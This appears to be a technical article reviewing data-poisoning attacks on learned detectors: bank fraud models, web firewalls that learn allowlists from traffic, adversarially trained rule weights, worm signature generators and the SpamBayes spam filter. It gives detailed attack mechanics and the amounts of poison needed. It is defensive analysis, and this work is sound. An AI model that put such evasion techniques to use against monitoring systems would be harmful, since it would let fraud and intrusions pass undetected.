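The simulated attacker can read each victim's past transfers, watch new ones and submit transfers in the victim's name. In practice, this requires malware on the victim's device or something similar. Lunghi and colleagues consider that too much work at scale, but the simulated thefts involve only 30 victims. An attacker with no knowledge steals an average of about €1,400 to €11,700 from each victim, and the higher figure might well justify the effort.

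The data for the surrogate would be harder to get. Paladini and colleagues say that this is a difficult assumption to satisfy, because banks do not publish their customers' transfers. Yet even their attacker with "no knowledge" had records of more than half a million transfers from the bank under attack. The equivalent attacker in Carminati and colleagues' tests also had records from the target bank. Paladini and colleagues' attacker also computed aggregated features in much the same way as the bank. A thief without these advantages would probably lose more victims at the first attempt.

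The most doubtful assumption is that no victim reports a theft. In the simulation, a victim is safe only if the detector flags a transfer. The attack lasts up to two months, whereas in Nguyen and colleagues' data, most compromised cards were blocked within ten days. The speed may differ for transfers, but two months of silence from every victim the detector misses seems very unlikely.

Early reports would cost the thief a lot because the stolen amounts grow each week. Suppose the thief takes €100 from a victim in the first week and 50% more each week after that. Over eight weeks, the total is about €4,930, of which the first two weeks contribute €250, or 5%. At the slowest growth in the experiment (21% a week), the first two weeks would contribute about 13%, and at the fastest, less than 1%. If the bank also relabels the reported transfers as fraud, retraining on them would teach the model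 to block similar transfers instead of approving them.

Customers do not always notice fraud, however. *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (2024) surveyed card-fraud victims and found that 75 had discovered the fraud from a statement and 53 from a notification. Those who relied on notifications tended to notice sooner. If a customer waits for a monthly statement, a fraudulent payment could stay in the training data through several weekly retrainings. The survey could include only people who had eventually noticed the fraud, and some seem to have misread the question about timing. Malware that alters what victims see in their online bank might also hide the transfers for a while, though it could not change a paper statement.

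One simplification made the attack harder. The researchers set a low threshold for flagging transfers, and their detectors wrongly flagged between 4.4% and 9.4% of genuine ones. At least three-quarters of the alerts were false. A bank with a higher threshold would let more fraud through from the start.

*Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Ventura's 2021–22 master's thesis at the same university, shows how much the attack depends on victims staying silent. It extended an earlier version of the attack by Monti, who co-wrote *Fraud Detection Under Siege*. Ventura's attacker combined several models to screen the frauds, and the thesis covered eight detectors. With full knowledge and a cautious strategy, the attacker stole from about €975,000 to more than €2,500,000 through transfers within Italy. When the attacker had partial knowledge, the detectors caught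 the attack for at most half of the victims, compared with more than 58% in Monti's version.

Each of Ventura's attacks had only 15 victims, so those totals average €65,000 to more than €165,000 per person. Almost anyone would notice such a loss, and many people don't have that much in an account. The thesis is good evidence that a better surrogate makes an attacker harder to detect, but its euro figures are weak evidence of how much a thief could really take. Transfers abroad, which look more suspicious, brought in only about €70,000 to €175,000 in the same setting.

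### Flipped labels in fraud data

Much research on poisoning assumes a more powerful attacker, who can change the labels directly. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) defines a label-flipping attack as one in which the attacker alters labels in the training data but leaves the rest of each example unchanged. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) studies these attacks and proposes a defence that finds suspicious examples and relabels them.

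Paladini and colleagues' attacker can't flip labels directly, because the bank assigns them. The attacker can only submit a fraudulent payment and hope the bank labels it legitimate. Someone inside the bank, or someone who has broken into its records, could flip labels directly. Customers can also cause legitimate payments to be labeled as fraud by disputing purchases they made.

*Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports a label-flipping experiment on insurance claims. The attack reduced the model's recall, the share of fraudulent claims it caught, from 88% to 47%, and its accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%. The attacker swapped 5% of the labels at random, according to Zeng, Zhao and colleagues' survey of attacks on financial AI, *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026).

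Changing 5 per cent of the labels can mislabel a large share of the frauds. Suppose 80 of every 1,000 claims are fraudulent and the attacker swaps the labels of 25 fraudulent claims with those of 25 genuine ones. That changes 50 labels, and nearly a third of the frauds now carry the wrong one. A fraudster who can only submit claims or payments would find it very hard to do this much damage.

The comparison also seems flawed. The paper gives an F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alerts that are correct, so we can estimate what share of the tested claims were fraudulent. The scores before the attack imply about 8%, and those after it about 20%. If both models had classified the same claims, the two figures would match. The researchers may have tested the models on different data, or one of the scores may be wrong, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

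Gradual poisoning is closer to what an outsider could attempt. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which an attacker added a few malicious examples before each round of retraining. The share of wrong classifications was 0% after the first round, 0.21% after the fifth and 0.73% after the tenth, but 30% by the fifteenth. An operator who checked only the overall error rate would have seen almost no warning for the first ten rounds.

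The data in that experiment were artificial and had only two features. Zeng and colleagues think the method would transfer to fraud and credit models, but they don't report testing this. They also note that researchers have validated many defences only on simplified benchmarks. In a payment system that retrains every two weeks, fifteen rounds take about seven months, and by then cardholders would have reported many of the early frauds. Those reports help the model only if the operator corrects the labels of payments already used for training.

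## Firewalls that learn normal traffic from live requests

If an attack passes while a firewall is learning what normal requests look like, the firewall can learn it as an example of normal traffic and may then accept similar attacks for as long as the learned rule stays in place. A bank that trains its fraud model on an undetected fraud may still hear about it later from the cardholder, but the firewall's operator gets no such correction.

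### From requests to an allowlist

Suppose an online shop has form fields for quantity and username. In 1,000 recorded requests, the quantity is always a whole number from 1 to 24, and every username consists of 3 to 18 letters, digits and hyphens. The firewall can use these patterns to generate an allowlist rule for each field, which an operator would otherwise write by hand.

It is hard to know how far a firewall should generalise from the traffic it has seen. It has to accept new usernames, or it would lock out every new customer, but if it accepted any text it would stop nothing. Past traffic also can't show whether an order for 30 headphones is impossible or just hasn't happened yet.

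An attacker who wants to widen these rules has to get a request into the training data. Operators usually leave out requests that the firewall's existing rules blocked, and some learning systems also ignore requests that the application answered with an error. When both exclusions apply, a malicious request can contaminate the allowlist only if it passed the existing rules and the application answered it without an error.

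This filtering helps less than it seems to, because an attacker can often find a version of an attack that passes, as Qu and colleagues showed. The attacks that pass are the ones the existing rules miss, and those are the attacks the allowlist should stop. A normal response also doesn't prove that the application accepted the input. Many websites report a wrong password on an ordinary page with the status code for success, so a failed login can still count as a good example.

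### Profiles of each field

Kruegel and Vigna (2003), in *Anomaly Detection of Web-based Attacks*, described a program that learns what normal requests look like from a web server's log. They knew of no earlier such system for web applications. The program keeps only requests that succeeded and builds a separate profile for each page or script that receives them.

The profile consists of six models. Four examine each value: its length, how evenly it uses different characters, its structure, and whether it comes from a small fixed set such as "yes" and "no". The other two examine which fields appear together and in what order, because people who write attacks by hand often don't copy everything the real form sends. To generalise beyond the training values, the structure model starts with a description that fits them exactly, then simplifies it step by step until the gain in simplicity no longer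 makes up for the looser fit.

Each model m gives a probability p_m, which is low for an unusual value. The program combines them, with a weight w_m for each model, into

anomaly score = Σ w_m (1 − p_m).

The length model, for example, uses σ²/(l − μ)², where l is the length of the new value and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the training lengths. If usernames average 8 characters with a variance of 4, a name of 12 characters gets 4/16 = 0.25, while a string of 108 characters gets 4/10,000 = 0.0004.

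The program also sets its alarm threshold from the training data, at 10% above the highest score there. One attack among those requests can therefore push the threshold above the attack's own score. The model of field combinations is just as easy to contaminate, because it accepts any combination it has seen once. Kruegel and Vigna assumed that their training data contained no attacks. Their logs contained many requests from internet worms, but the worms targeted software that these servers didn't run, so the requests failed and the program ignored them.

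If the one hour in a log from Google was typical, the program would have raised almost 5,000 alerts a day, or about 0.04% of requests. Kruegel and Vigna thought one or two full-time employees could check the alerts. A firewall has to decide immediately, so it would have blocked the flagged requests. Nearly half of the false alarms came from people who had searched for very long text or used unusual characters.

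By contrast, a log from the University of California, Santa Barbara had too few requests to train on for most programs. It contained 7,993 relevant requests over 297 days, spread across 395 programs, or about 20 each. The researchers set the training period at 1,000 requests per program, which at most seven of the 395 could have reached. Robertson, Maggi and colleagues address uneven traffic in *Effective Anomaly Detection with Scarce Training Data* (2010).

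### Moving the boundary a little at a time

If an attack is too unusual for the firewall to accept, the attacker can try to change what the firewall treats as normal. The attacker sends requests that are only just acceptable, waits for the model to learn from them, and then sends slightly stranger ones. Researchers call this "boiling frog" poisoning. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) evaluated poisoning techniques against a detector of unusual network traffic and developed a defence. The detector used traffic volumes on network links, so the results don't show how many web requests a similar attack would need.

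In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) study a detector simple enough to analyze exactly. The detector turns each request into a point and computes the mean of the points it has accepted. It accepts a new point if it lies within a fixed distance of the mean, called the radius. The attacker's best strategy is to place each point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the attack they eventually want to get through.

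If the detector keeps a fixed window of n points, each of these pulls the mean along by 1/n of a radius. After i points, the mean has moved by

D = i/n

radii. If the detector instead remembers every point it has accepted, each new one counts for less than the last, and the movement is at most ln(1 + i/n). To move the mean by D radii, the attacker then needs at least

i = n(e^D − 1)

points. The table gives both results for a detector that starts with 1,000 points, assuming that the attacker supplies every new one.

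| Distance the mean has to move | Points needed, fixed window | Points needed, unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 180 | 197 |
| 1 radius | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 2 radii | 2,000 | 6,389 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | 19,086 |

Unlimited memory looks much safer in the last row, but it makes the detector slow to adapt when the website changes. Real attacks also may not have to move the mean that far. In the 2010 preprint of the same paper, Kloft and Laskov compared 20 kinds of attack with real web requests and found that the attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. At those distances, unlimited memory hardly helps. When the attacker supplied all the new points to a detector with a window of 250 real requests, even the hardest of the 20 attacks needed fewer than 90 points.

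A busy website also receives legitimate requests, which keep pulling the mean back. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the traffic, the two forces balance where ν = (1 − ν)D, so the mean moves on average by no more than

D = ν/(1 − ν).

With 5% of the traffic, the attacker can move the mean by at most about 0.05 radii, even after years. Moving it by three radii would take 75% of the traffic. For the 20 real attacks, Kloft and Laskov calculated that the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2%. They checked this by simulating one attack that should have needed 15.2%. It failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

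Supplying 5% of a large shop's traffic would be expensive and conspicuous, but on a page that gets 20 requests a year, a single request is 5% of the annual traffic.

The calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting legitimate requests. Once the mean has moved far enough that the detector rejects some of them, those requests no longer pull the mean back, and the attacker progresses faster. Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest monitoring the false positive rate. If it rises above a limit, the operator restores an earlier, safe version of the model and pauses learning. Their detector started with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and they found 0.5% a reasonable limit.

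### Two bad requests in a thousand

That alarm works only if poisoning moves the accepted region so that some legitimate requests fall outside it. If poisoning only enlarges the region, every request that passed before still passes, and the false positive rate doesn't rise.

*WAPP* (September 2026) measured how little poison this takes. Most of its authors work for Cyshield, a security company in Cairo that supported the research. The team tested a system that learns allowlist rules from live traffic and enforces them on the Coraza firewall alongside the CRS. The system protected three demonstration websites. Juice Shop and DVWA are public practice sites for security testing, and the team ran the third, Airport, locally.

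The first experiment used the username field of DVWA's login page and trained a rule on unfiltered traffic. The training data contained 990 legitimate records, to which the team added attacks logged as successful and unflagged. With no poisoned records, the rule blocked all ten test attacks. When 0.2% of the records were poisoned (roughly two records), it let through about 17% of the attacks, and at 0.5% (roughly five) it let through half. From 1% (roughly ten) upwards, it let through all of them.

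The results below 1% are averages of three runs, so the 17% is about five passes in 30 attempts. The false positive rate stayed at zero, but the team measured it with only 15 legitimate usernames.

Kloft and Laskov's attacker needed to control at least 5% of the traffic to get past a detector that averages its data. The rules in the username experiment list which characters a field may contain, and the unfiltered learner seems to have added a character to the list after seeing it in very few requests. More legitimate traffic would dilute a bad request's effect on an average, but it wouldn't remove a character from the list.

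Even without poisoning, the rule for Airport's comment field let through three of the ten attacks, because ordinary comments contain apostrophes, slashes and other punctuation, some of which attackers also need. With 1% poisoned traffic, the rule let through all ten.

### How the score works

To compare defences, the *WAPP* team combined two measurements. The evasion rate E is the share of test attacks that the learned rules admit. The contamination rate C is the share of rules that admit at least one attack. The score is 1 minus their harmonic mean:

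score = 1 − 2EC/(E + C).

The team calculated the score for an artificial set of Airport traffic with 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned training records. Without filtering, the learned rules admitted 23 of 66 test attacks, so E = 0.3485. Eight of the 11 rules admitted at least one attack, so C = 0.7273. The harmonic mean of E and C is 2 × 0.3485 × 0.7273 / (0.3485 + 0.7273) ≈ 0.47, so the score is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53.

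The team calls a policy "resilient" if it scores at least 0.90 and "broken" if it scores below 0.60. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so a bad policy can score well. If every rule let through at least one attack but only 5% of the attacks passed, the score would be about 0.90 and the policy would count as resilient.

The score also doesn't count false positives, so a firewall that blocked every request would get a perfect 1. The team sets a separate limit of 5% on legitimate requests blocked, and readers need to check the false positive rate as well as the score.

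### Seven signals of trust

The defence uses seven signals to decide what to learn from. None of them requires traffic already known to be clean, which few operators have when they first install a firewall. The team tested all 128 combinations of signals. The last column gives each signal's Shapley value, the average amount it adds to the score across all possible orders of switching the signals on.

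| Signal | Default setting | Effect | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall alerts | On | Drops requests that the existing rules flagged, and bans a source after three alerts | 0.097 |
| Response status | On | Keeps only requests that the application answered successfully | 0.097 |
| Number of sources | At least 50 | Makes no rule for a page until enough different addresses have used it | 0.009 |
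| Number of observations | At least 50 | Makes no rule until the page has received enough requests | 0.009 |
| Spread over time | At least 12 hours | Ignores short bursts of traffic | 0.009 |
| Cap per source | Off | Limits how many requests count from one address | 0 |
| Character floor | 90% | Admits a special character only if at least 90% of the recorded values contain it | 0.149 |

With all seven signals switched on, the evasion rate fell to 9%, the contamination rate fell to 11%, and the score rose from 0.53 to 0.90. Kruegel and Vigna's method scored 0.62 on the same data. The seven signals also scored 0.90 against each of five simulated attackers.

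Part of this improvement comes from a weak baseline. The unfiltered learner also learned from requests that the firewall had already flagged as attacks, which a sensible operator would not allow. Dropping those requests alone raised the score to 0.73, so the fairer comparison is between 0.73 and 0.90. Most of that difference comes from the character floor, since removing it while keeping the other six signals lowered the score to 0.77.

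The record filters let through 40 of the 116 poisoned records. The floor limits the harm from these without having to find them. Suppose legitimate users include a certain character in a share s of their values. To get it above a floor f, the attacker has to supply at least

(f − s)/(1 − s)

of all the values. With a floor of 90% and a character that nobody else uses, that means nine requests for every legitimate one. In the team's comment data, 73% of comments contained a full stop, and an attacker would still need 63% of the traffic to make the rule accept it.

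The team also simulated an attacker who used enough addresses and waited long enough to satisfy the source and time signals. The character the attacker wanted to add never appeared in more than half of the values, so the rule never admitted it. The test shows that this floor works against an attacker with up to half of the traffic, and few attackers on a busy website will have more.

However, the floor can also cause the firewall to block honest users. Every comment in the team's data contained a space. If more than a tenth had been a single word, whether by chance or because somebody sent them on purpose, the rule would have stopped accepting spaces and blocked nearly everyone else.

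### The price for legitimate users

The score of 0.90 comes from the artificial Airport data, on which the firewall, using seven signals, blocked only 2.2% of legitimate requests. None of the legitimate requests in that data contained comments or other text with much punctuation. The team then ran the default version, which uses six signals, on the live demonstration sites. No attack passed at any poisoning level up to 10%, but the firewall blocked 12 of 15 legitimate logins and every legitimate comment.

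No operator could use such a firewall. The rule for the comment field would reject "Great product, arrived on time!" because too few of the recorded comments contained a comma or an exclamation mark. The rule for usernames failed for a similar reason, since only a minority of people put a separator such as a hyphen in their name.

Lowering the floor fixes this. In a separate test with 43 legitimate usernames, the rule blocked 28 with a 90% floor, 13 with a 20% floor, and none with a 10% floor. The rule stopped all 13 real attacks at each setting, though at 10% it let through two unusual inputs that were not attacks.

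The team reports no poisoning test with a floor of 10%, although that floor looks like the obvious choice given these results. The lowest floor it compared on poisoned data was 70%. At a floor of 10%, by the formula above, an attacker would need only a tenth of the traffic to add a character that nobody else uses. To add a slash, which 7% of the legitimate comments contained, the attacker would need only 3%. An operator who lowers the floor to spare honest customers therefore gives up much of the protection that raised the score.

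The team's other solution is to let the operator choose which characters each field allows. When they allowed full stops in comments, the firewall accepted "Great product. Thanks" and still blocked an attack that depended on slashes. This seems sensible for a small website with few text fields. On a site with hundreds, someone would have to do much of the manual work that automatic learning was supposed to save.

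### Rules from a language model

Another way to reduce false positives is to have a language model write the rules, since it may write rules that allow apostrophes in surnames. *WAPP* gave the Qwen3.5-27B model the same traffic summaries that its statistical method used.

On the username field, both rules blocked all ten attacks. The statistical rule also blocked 38 of 50 legitimate usernames, while the language model's rule blocked none of them. On comments, the statistical rule blocked all ten attacks and 39 of 50 legitimate comments. The language model's rule blocked eight of the ten attacks and 13 of the 50 legitimate comments.

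The team nevertheless chose the statistical method as its default. It costs nothing to run and always gives the same result, and six of its seven rules rejected requests with unknown extra fields, which none of the language model's rules did. Cost is a weak reason, because all 15 runs of the language model cost 27 cents in total. Rejecting unknown fields matters more, but an operator could add that check with ordinary code, whichever method wrote the rest of the rule. For a login page, a rule that admits all customers seems clearly better than one that turns away three-quarters of them.

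Both methods received clean training data, which is a bigger gap in the comparison. If the examples included an attack, a language model might identify it and leave it out, or it might treat the unusual characters as necessary for that field.

### Attacks that the ordinary rules miss

An allowlist is worth the effort only if it stops attacks that the existing rules miss. The team tried 11 modified attacks against the CRS at its lowest paranoia level and recommended threshold, and five passed. It then sent those five to two Airport fields with narrow learned rules: a page number, and a search term limited to letters, digits and spaces. The allowlist blocked all ten requests and let through two legitimate ones.

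Two legitimate requests are far too few to estimate the false positive rate. The result on attacks is more convincing because the mechanism is simple. All five attacks contained punctuation, which neither field allows, and a rewritten attack would still be blocked unless it used only permitted characters.

In a wider test on DVWA and Juice Shop, 12 of 100 attacks on Juice Shop got through, all of them at pages whose address contains a number. The attack text changed the address so much that the firewall no longer applied the page's rule. An operator who uses learned rules therefore also needs a rule for addresses that match none of the known pages. The firewall still blocked too many legitimate requests, 12.6% on DVWA and 17.3% on Juice Shop, most of them involving text fields.

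### How much evidence vendors require

Several commercial firewalls also learn from traffic, and their vendors require a minimum amount of evidence before a rule takes effect. The next table gives the figures that *WAPP* cites from the vendors' documents. Some of these documents are old, so operators should check the values for their installed version.

| Firewall | Date of document | Different sources | Observations | Period |
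|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperva | 2014 | 50 | 50 | 12 hours |
| Fortinet FortiWeb | 2023 | No figure cited | 400 | No figure cited |
| Broadcom Avi | 2024 | No figure cited | 100 | No figure cited |
| F5 | 2018 and 2023 | Minimum, no figure cited | Minimum, no figure cited | No figure cited |

Cyshield's researchers took their defaults of 50 sources, 50 observations and 12 hours from the Imperva document. In their tests, these three signals together accounted for less than a tenth of the total improvement. The signals mainly stopped the system from making rules for pages that hardly anyone except the attacker had visited.

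Requiring a minimum number of observations for a whole page does little once honest visitors have met that minimum. If the minimum is 50 and an attacker sends one bad request after 50 people have used a login page, the page meets the minimum and the firewall learns from the bad request too. Raising the minimum to 400 helps a system that averages its data, but not one that accepts any character it has seen.

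More evidence also doesn't guarantee that a rule will accept legitimate input. The team scored each rule from 0 to 1 by the amount of evidence behind it. In a test with artificial values, rules that scored at least 0.59 blocked no legitimate input, but the username rule that blocked 28 of 43 realistic names had a score of 0.77. The team concluded that an operator should first run each rule in a mode that only records what it would block, and test it with realistic legitimate requests.

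An operator could also apply the minimum to each character instead of the whole page, so that a hyphen would count as normal once 50 different sources had used it. On a website where 5% of the 100,000 users have a hyphen in their name, this rule would soon accept hyphens, whereas a 90% floor never would. But an attacker with 50 addresses could get any other character accepted too, and this wouldn't get harder as the website grew, whereas supplying a given share of the traffic would.

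## Training a classifier on the attacker's own probes

A firewall can learn an allowlist from legitimate requests alone. The operator's log also contains attacks, and the operator can train a classifier on them to recognise similar ones. Each blocked probe then gives the operator, without extra work, an example of what attackers are currently trying. But the attackers decide what the probes contain, and a probe that passed looks like a legitimate request in the log.

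### The worst version of each attack

Ordinary training adjusts a model until it makes few mistakes on the examples in its training data. Such a model may recognise an attack and still miss a rewritten version. In adversarial training, the operator searches for the version of each attack that the current model handles worst, then adjusts the model to get that version right too. In symbols, the operator looks for the model parameters θ that give the smallest value of

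Σᵢ max_{x′ ∈ V(xᵢ)} L(f_θ(x′), yᵢ).

Here xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is its correct label and f_θ(x′) is the model's output for a variant x′. The loss L increases as the output gets further from the label. V(xᵢ) is the set of permitted variants of xᵢ. For an attack, it should contain every rewriting that still does the same harm. For a legitimate input, it can contain only that input.

Suppose a classifier blocks everything that scores above 0.5, and gives three versions of one attack scores of 0.98, 0.81 and 0.40. A common loss for attacks is −ln(score), which comes to 0.02, 0.21 and 0.92. Only the third version passes, and it contributes most of the total loss. Retraining to raise its score may lower another version's score, so the operator has to alternate between searching for versions that pass and retraining.

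If V leaves out changes that attackers can make, the model won't be trained to handle them, but if V includes changes that nobody can make, the model may lose accuracy by guarding against attacks that will never happen. For a stolen card, V would contain other amounts and times of day, but not another payment history.

### Generated variants and logged probes

A defender can produce attack variants by running a search tool such as WAF-A-MoLE against its own model. The malicious label is certain as long as the rewritten attack still works. If the rewriting broke the attack, the model learns to block text that may be harmless. The tool also makes only the kinds of change that its programmers thought of.

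Logged probes come from real attackers, who may try changes that the defender has never considered. But an attacker usually stops searching when a request passes, so the log is a poor substitute for the maximum in the formula. If the attacker sends ten versions and the tenth passes, the log contains nine correctly labelled attacks that the model already blocks, so training on them changes little. The model needs to learn to block the tenth, but the log labels it as legitimate.

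Training on that wrong label makes the classifier worse. In the example above, the version that scores 0.40 now has a loss of −ln(1 − 0.40) = 0.51, and training reduces this loss by pushing the score below 0.40.

Training on the log also gives the most weight to the requests attackers send most often, which may not be the most dangerous ones. Unless the operator removes duplicates, a scanner that sends one request 10,000 times adds 10,000 training examples, while an attacker who practises on a private copy of the firewall adds at most one. A sensible compromise is to use blocked probes from the log as starting points for the defender's own search.

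### Learning the weights of the CRS rules

Montaruli and colleagues adversarially trained a firewall on attack variants they generated themselves, and published the journal version in June 2025. Their method, ModSec-AdvLearn, keeps the CRS rules for SQL injection but replaces the points experts assigned to them with weights that a model learns from labelled requests. The model receives each request as a list of 62 zeros and ones, one for each rule, where 1 means that the rule matched.

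If the model is linear, its learned weights can directly replace the usual 2 to 5 points in the firewall rules. A weight of zero means the rule is unnecessary, and a negative weight means that a match makes the request look more legitimate. The team also tried random forests, which are harder to fit into the existing rules and harder for an engineer to interpret.

They hardened the models in two ways. The first assumes that an attacker can switch any λ rules on or off. Against a linear model, the attacker would choose the rules with the largest weights, so the attack can change the score by at most λ times the largest weight. The maximum in the formula then becomes a penalty on that weight, and the operator doesn't have to generate any attacks. For example, if a request scores 10 points, with 8 from one rule and 1 each from two others, switching off one rule can remove 8 points, but if five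 rules give 2 points each, it removes only 2.

Real attackers can't turn individual rules on or off, because one change to the text may stop two rules from matching and trigger a third. The second method therefore uses real rewritten attacks. For the first of two datasets, the team trained the model on 10,000 legitimate examples and 10,000 attacks. WAF-A-MoLE rewrote half of the attacks to lower the model's score, using up to 2,000 queries for each. The team labelled the rewritten attacks as attacks and retrained the model on them. They then tested each finished model on a separate set of attacks that WAF-A-MoLE had rewritten against that specific model.

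The table shows results on the first dataset. Each row uses the threshold at which the system wrongly flags 1% of legitimate examples, so the CRS row doesn't show how the firewall performs at the recommended threshold of 5.

| System | Ordinary attacks detected | Rewritten attacks detected | Rules used, out of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRS at paranoia level 2, its best level here | 66.8% | 45.9% | All rules up to level 2 |
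| Random forest, not hardened | 87.0% | 64.3% | 46 |
| Random forest, hardened | 87.2% | 84.9% | 47 |
| Sparse logistic regression, not hardened | 86.6% | 60.6% | 29 |
| Sparse logistic regression, hardened | 84.1% | 79.9% | 32 |

### What the headline percentages measure

According to the paper's summary, detection rose by up to 30%, robustness rose by up to 85%, and up to 50% of the rules were discarded. The first two figures are relative increases. Detection of ordinary attacks rose from 66.8% to 87.0%, a gain of 20 percentage points, or 30% of the original rate. The hardened forest detected 84.9% of rewritten attacks, up from 45.9%, a gain of 39 points, or 85% of the original rate. This 85% increase is easy to confuse with the final detection rate, which is coincidentally also about 85%.

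Adversarial training accounts for only about half of the second increase. Learning the weights from ordinary attacks raised detection from 45.9% to 64.3%, and adversarial training added the remaining 21 percentage points.

The figure for discarded rules comes from the sparse logistic regression (a version that sets as many weights to zero as it can), which used fewer than half of the rules. The forest that achieved the two increases used three-quarters of them. An operator who wants a simple change to an existing firewall would probably choose the logistic regression and accept slightly lower detection.

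The first dataset may also make the CRS look worse than it is. Its legitimate examples are program-generated SQL commands, which few visitors type into a web form. The second dataset uses legitimate requests based on real traffic. On that dataset, the CRS at its lowest paranoia level detected 92.8% of ordinary attacks and 59.5% of rewritten ones, while the hardened forest detected 99.7% and 95.1%. The gain on ordinary attacks is much smaller than on the first dataset, but the CRS still missed many rewritten attacks.

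A linear model with a cap on its weights did best on the second dataset, detecting 98.3% of rewritten attacks before it trained on any and 98.4% afterwards. On the first dataset, the same kind of model detected only 58.7% before this training and 81.8% afterwards. The cap is easy to add and worth trying, but an operator can't rely on it alone.

Montaruli and colleagues also looked at why hardening a linear model worked. WAF-A-MoLE could keep more than a third of the rules from firing, and the ordinary model had put most of its weight on those rules. Hardening moved weight to rules that the tool couldn't suppress and to rules that fired only on rewritten attacks. The latter detect traces of the rewriting itself, and an attacker with a different tool might not leave the same traces. The experiment didn't test this, because it used WAF-A-MoLE for both training and testing. It also covered only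 SQL injection and gave the tool the model's score instead of a hard label.

### Fifteen rounds of attack and retraining

The hardened firewall models went through one round of retraining. McFadden and colleagues ran 15 rounds on Android malware detectors, using their reinforcement learner REPLICANT as the attacker. In each round, they trained a new attacker from scratch against the current detector, collected every malicious app that got past the detector during training, and retrained the detector with those apps labelled as malicious. They gave the attacker full access to the detector's scores, as a defender testing its own model would.

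After each round, the attacker needed more training to find new examples. With a fixed amount, it found hardly any after five rounds, so the team doubled the amount every five rounds.

After 15 rounds of hardening, a newly trained attacker succeeded with 9.9% of its samples, averaged over seven detectors. An older attack, APG, which was not used in the hardening, succeeded with 16.3%. When the team hardened the detectors with APG's examples instead, APG still succeeded with 35.6% and REPLICANT with 62.4%. APG always picks the change that seems to help most, so its examples resemble one another, whereas REPLICANT's training produced many different ways past the detector. If most of the probes in an operator's log come from one bot, a model trained on that log may likewise learn to stop little besides that bot.

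Protection also depended on which changes the attacker could make. The team hardened detectors using only half of the code fragments that an attacker could add to an app. REPLICANT succeeded with 8.7% of its samples when it was limited to that same half, but with 91.3% when it could use all of the fragments.

Firewalls probably have the same problem, because attackers keep finding new ways to write a command. Payments may be easier to defend in this respect. A thief controls only a few features, so a defender can list most of the realistic changes in advance, much as Paladini and colleagues did for their artificial frauds. Nobody has shown that the 15-round results carry over to either kind of system.

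Hardening also lowered the average F1 score on ordinary apps in the first month after training, from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100. Over three years without updates, the hardened detectors averaged 29.5 and the unhardened ones 26.7. Both scores are so low that an operator would have to update the detector anyway.

Retraining a hardened detector on new data can undo the hardening. When the team retrained the hardened detectors each month with 400 newly labelled apps, the average F1 score rose to 47.9, but the attack's success rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding a round of attack and hardening to each update raised the F1 score to 49.0 and kept the attack's success rate at 0.6%. The attackers in this test didn't adapt to the updates, so a real attacker could succeed more often. It would be unwise to harden a fraud model once and then retrain it every fortnight on ordinary payments alone.

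### Ordinary content in blocked attacks

Training on blocked requests can cause harm even if every label is right. The attacker writes the whole request and can include ordinary text unrelated to the attack. A model trained on the request may treat that text as a sign of an attack and start blocking honest users who send it.

In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song studied this in programs that learn to recognise internet worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. Their main target was Polygraph, which compares worm traffic with normal traffic and produces a signature, a pattern for a filter to block. They assumed that every worm sample in the training data really was a worm.

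One version of Polygraph scores a request by multiplying together a factor for each suspicious feature it contains. The factor is the feature's frequency in attacks divided by its frequency in normal traffic. Suppose eight harmless words all appear in the same 5% of legitimate requests, and the attacker puts a random four of them into each attack. Each word then appears in 50% of attacks and 5% of legitimate requests, so it multiplies the score by 10. The text that does the damage appears in every attack and in one of every 5,000 legitimate requests, so it multiplies the score by 5,000.

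- An attack with four of the words scores 10⁴ × 5,000 = 50 million.
- An honest request with all eight words scores 10⁸ = 100 million.

Any threshold low enough to stop the attack also blocks 5% of legitimate traffic. If the operator raises the threshold to let those requests through, every such attack passes too. Collecting more attacks doesn't help, because they all have the same composition. The classifier errs because it treats the eight words as independent evidence, when they nearly always occur together.

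Another version of Polygraph flags a request only if it contains every feature that all the worm samples share. An attacker can defeat this by including irrelevant features at first and leaving them out later, so that the signature no longer matches. In a simulation with a million vulnerable computers, a worm using this trick infected 330,000 before Polygraph had a working signature, compared with about 5,000 for a worm without it.

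*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes attacks that turn a signature generator against the system it protects, so that its filter denies service to legitimate users. In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok examine a defence that tests each new signature on a collection of normal traffic and rejects it if it matches too much. They argue that this defence fails when normal traffic has certain common characteristics, and present two attacks that get past it. *Limits of Learning-based Signature*, a later conference presentation, gives lower bounds on how long any signature generator of this kind takes to find a correct signature when an adversary supplies the examples.

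Newsome and colleagues suggest training on attacks that the attacker didn't supply, or working out which part of a request causes the harm. The second approach means running the request on a monitored copy of the vulnerable software. Irrelevant words don't affect what the software does, so this method excludes them. A firewall operator could do this for a few suspicious requests, but it would be too slow for all of them.

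### A hundred emails against a spam filter

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested a similar attack on SpamBayes, a filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. The attack emails always entered the training data correctly labeled as spam, but their text consisted of tens of thousands of words that also occur in legitimate emails.

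SpamBayes gives each word a score of about p/(p + q), where p is the share of spam containing the word and q is the share of legitimate email containing it. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 emails of each kind, and an attacker adds 100 emails that each contain the whole dictionary.

- A common word, in 500 spam emails and 1,000 legitimate ones, goes from 0.33 to 0.37.
- A rare word, in no spam and five legitimate emails, goes from roughly 0 to 0.95.

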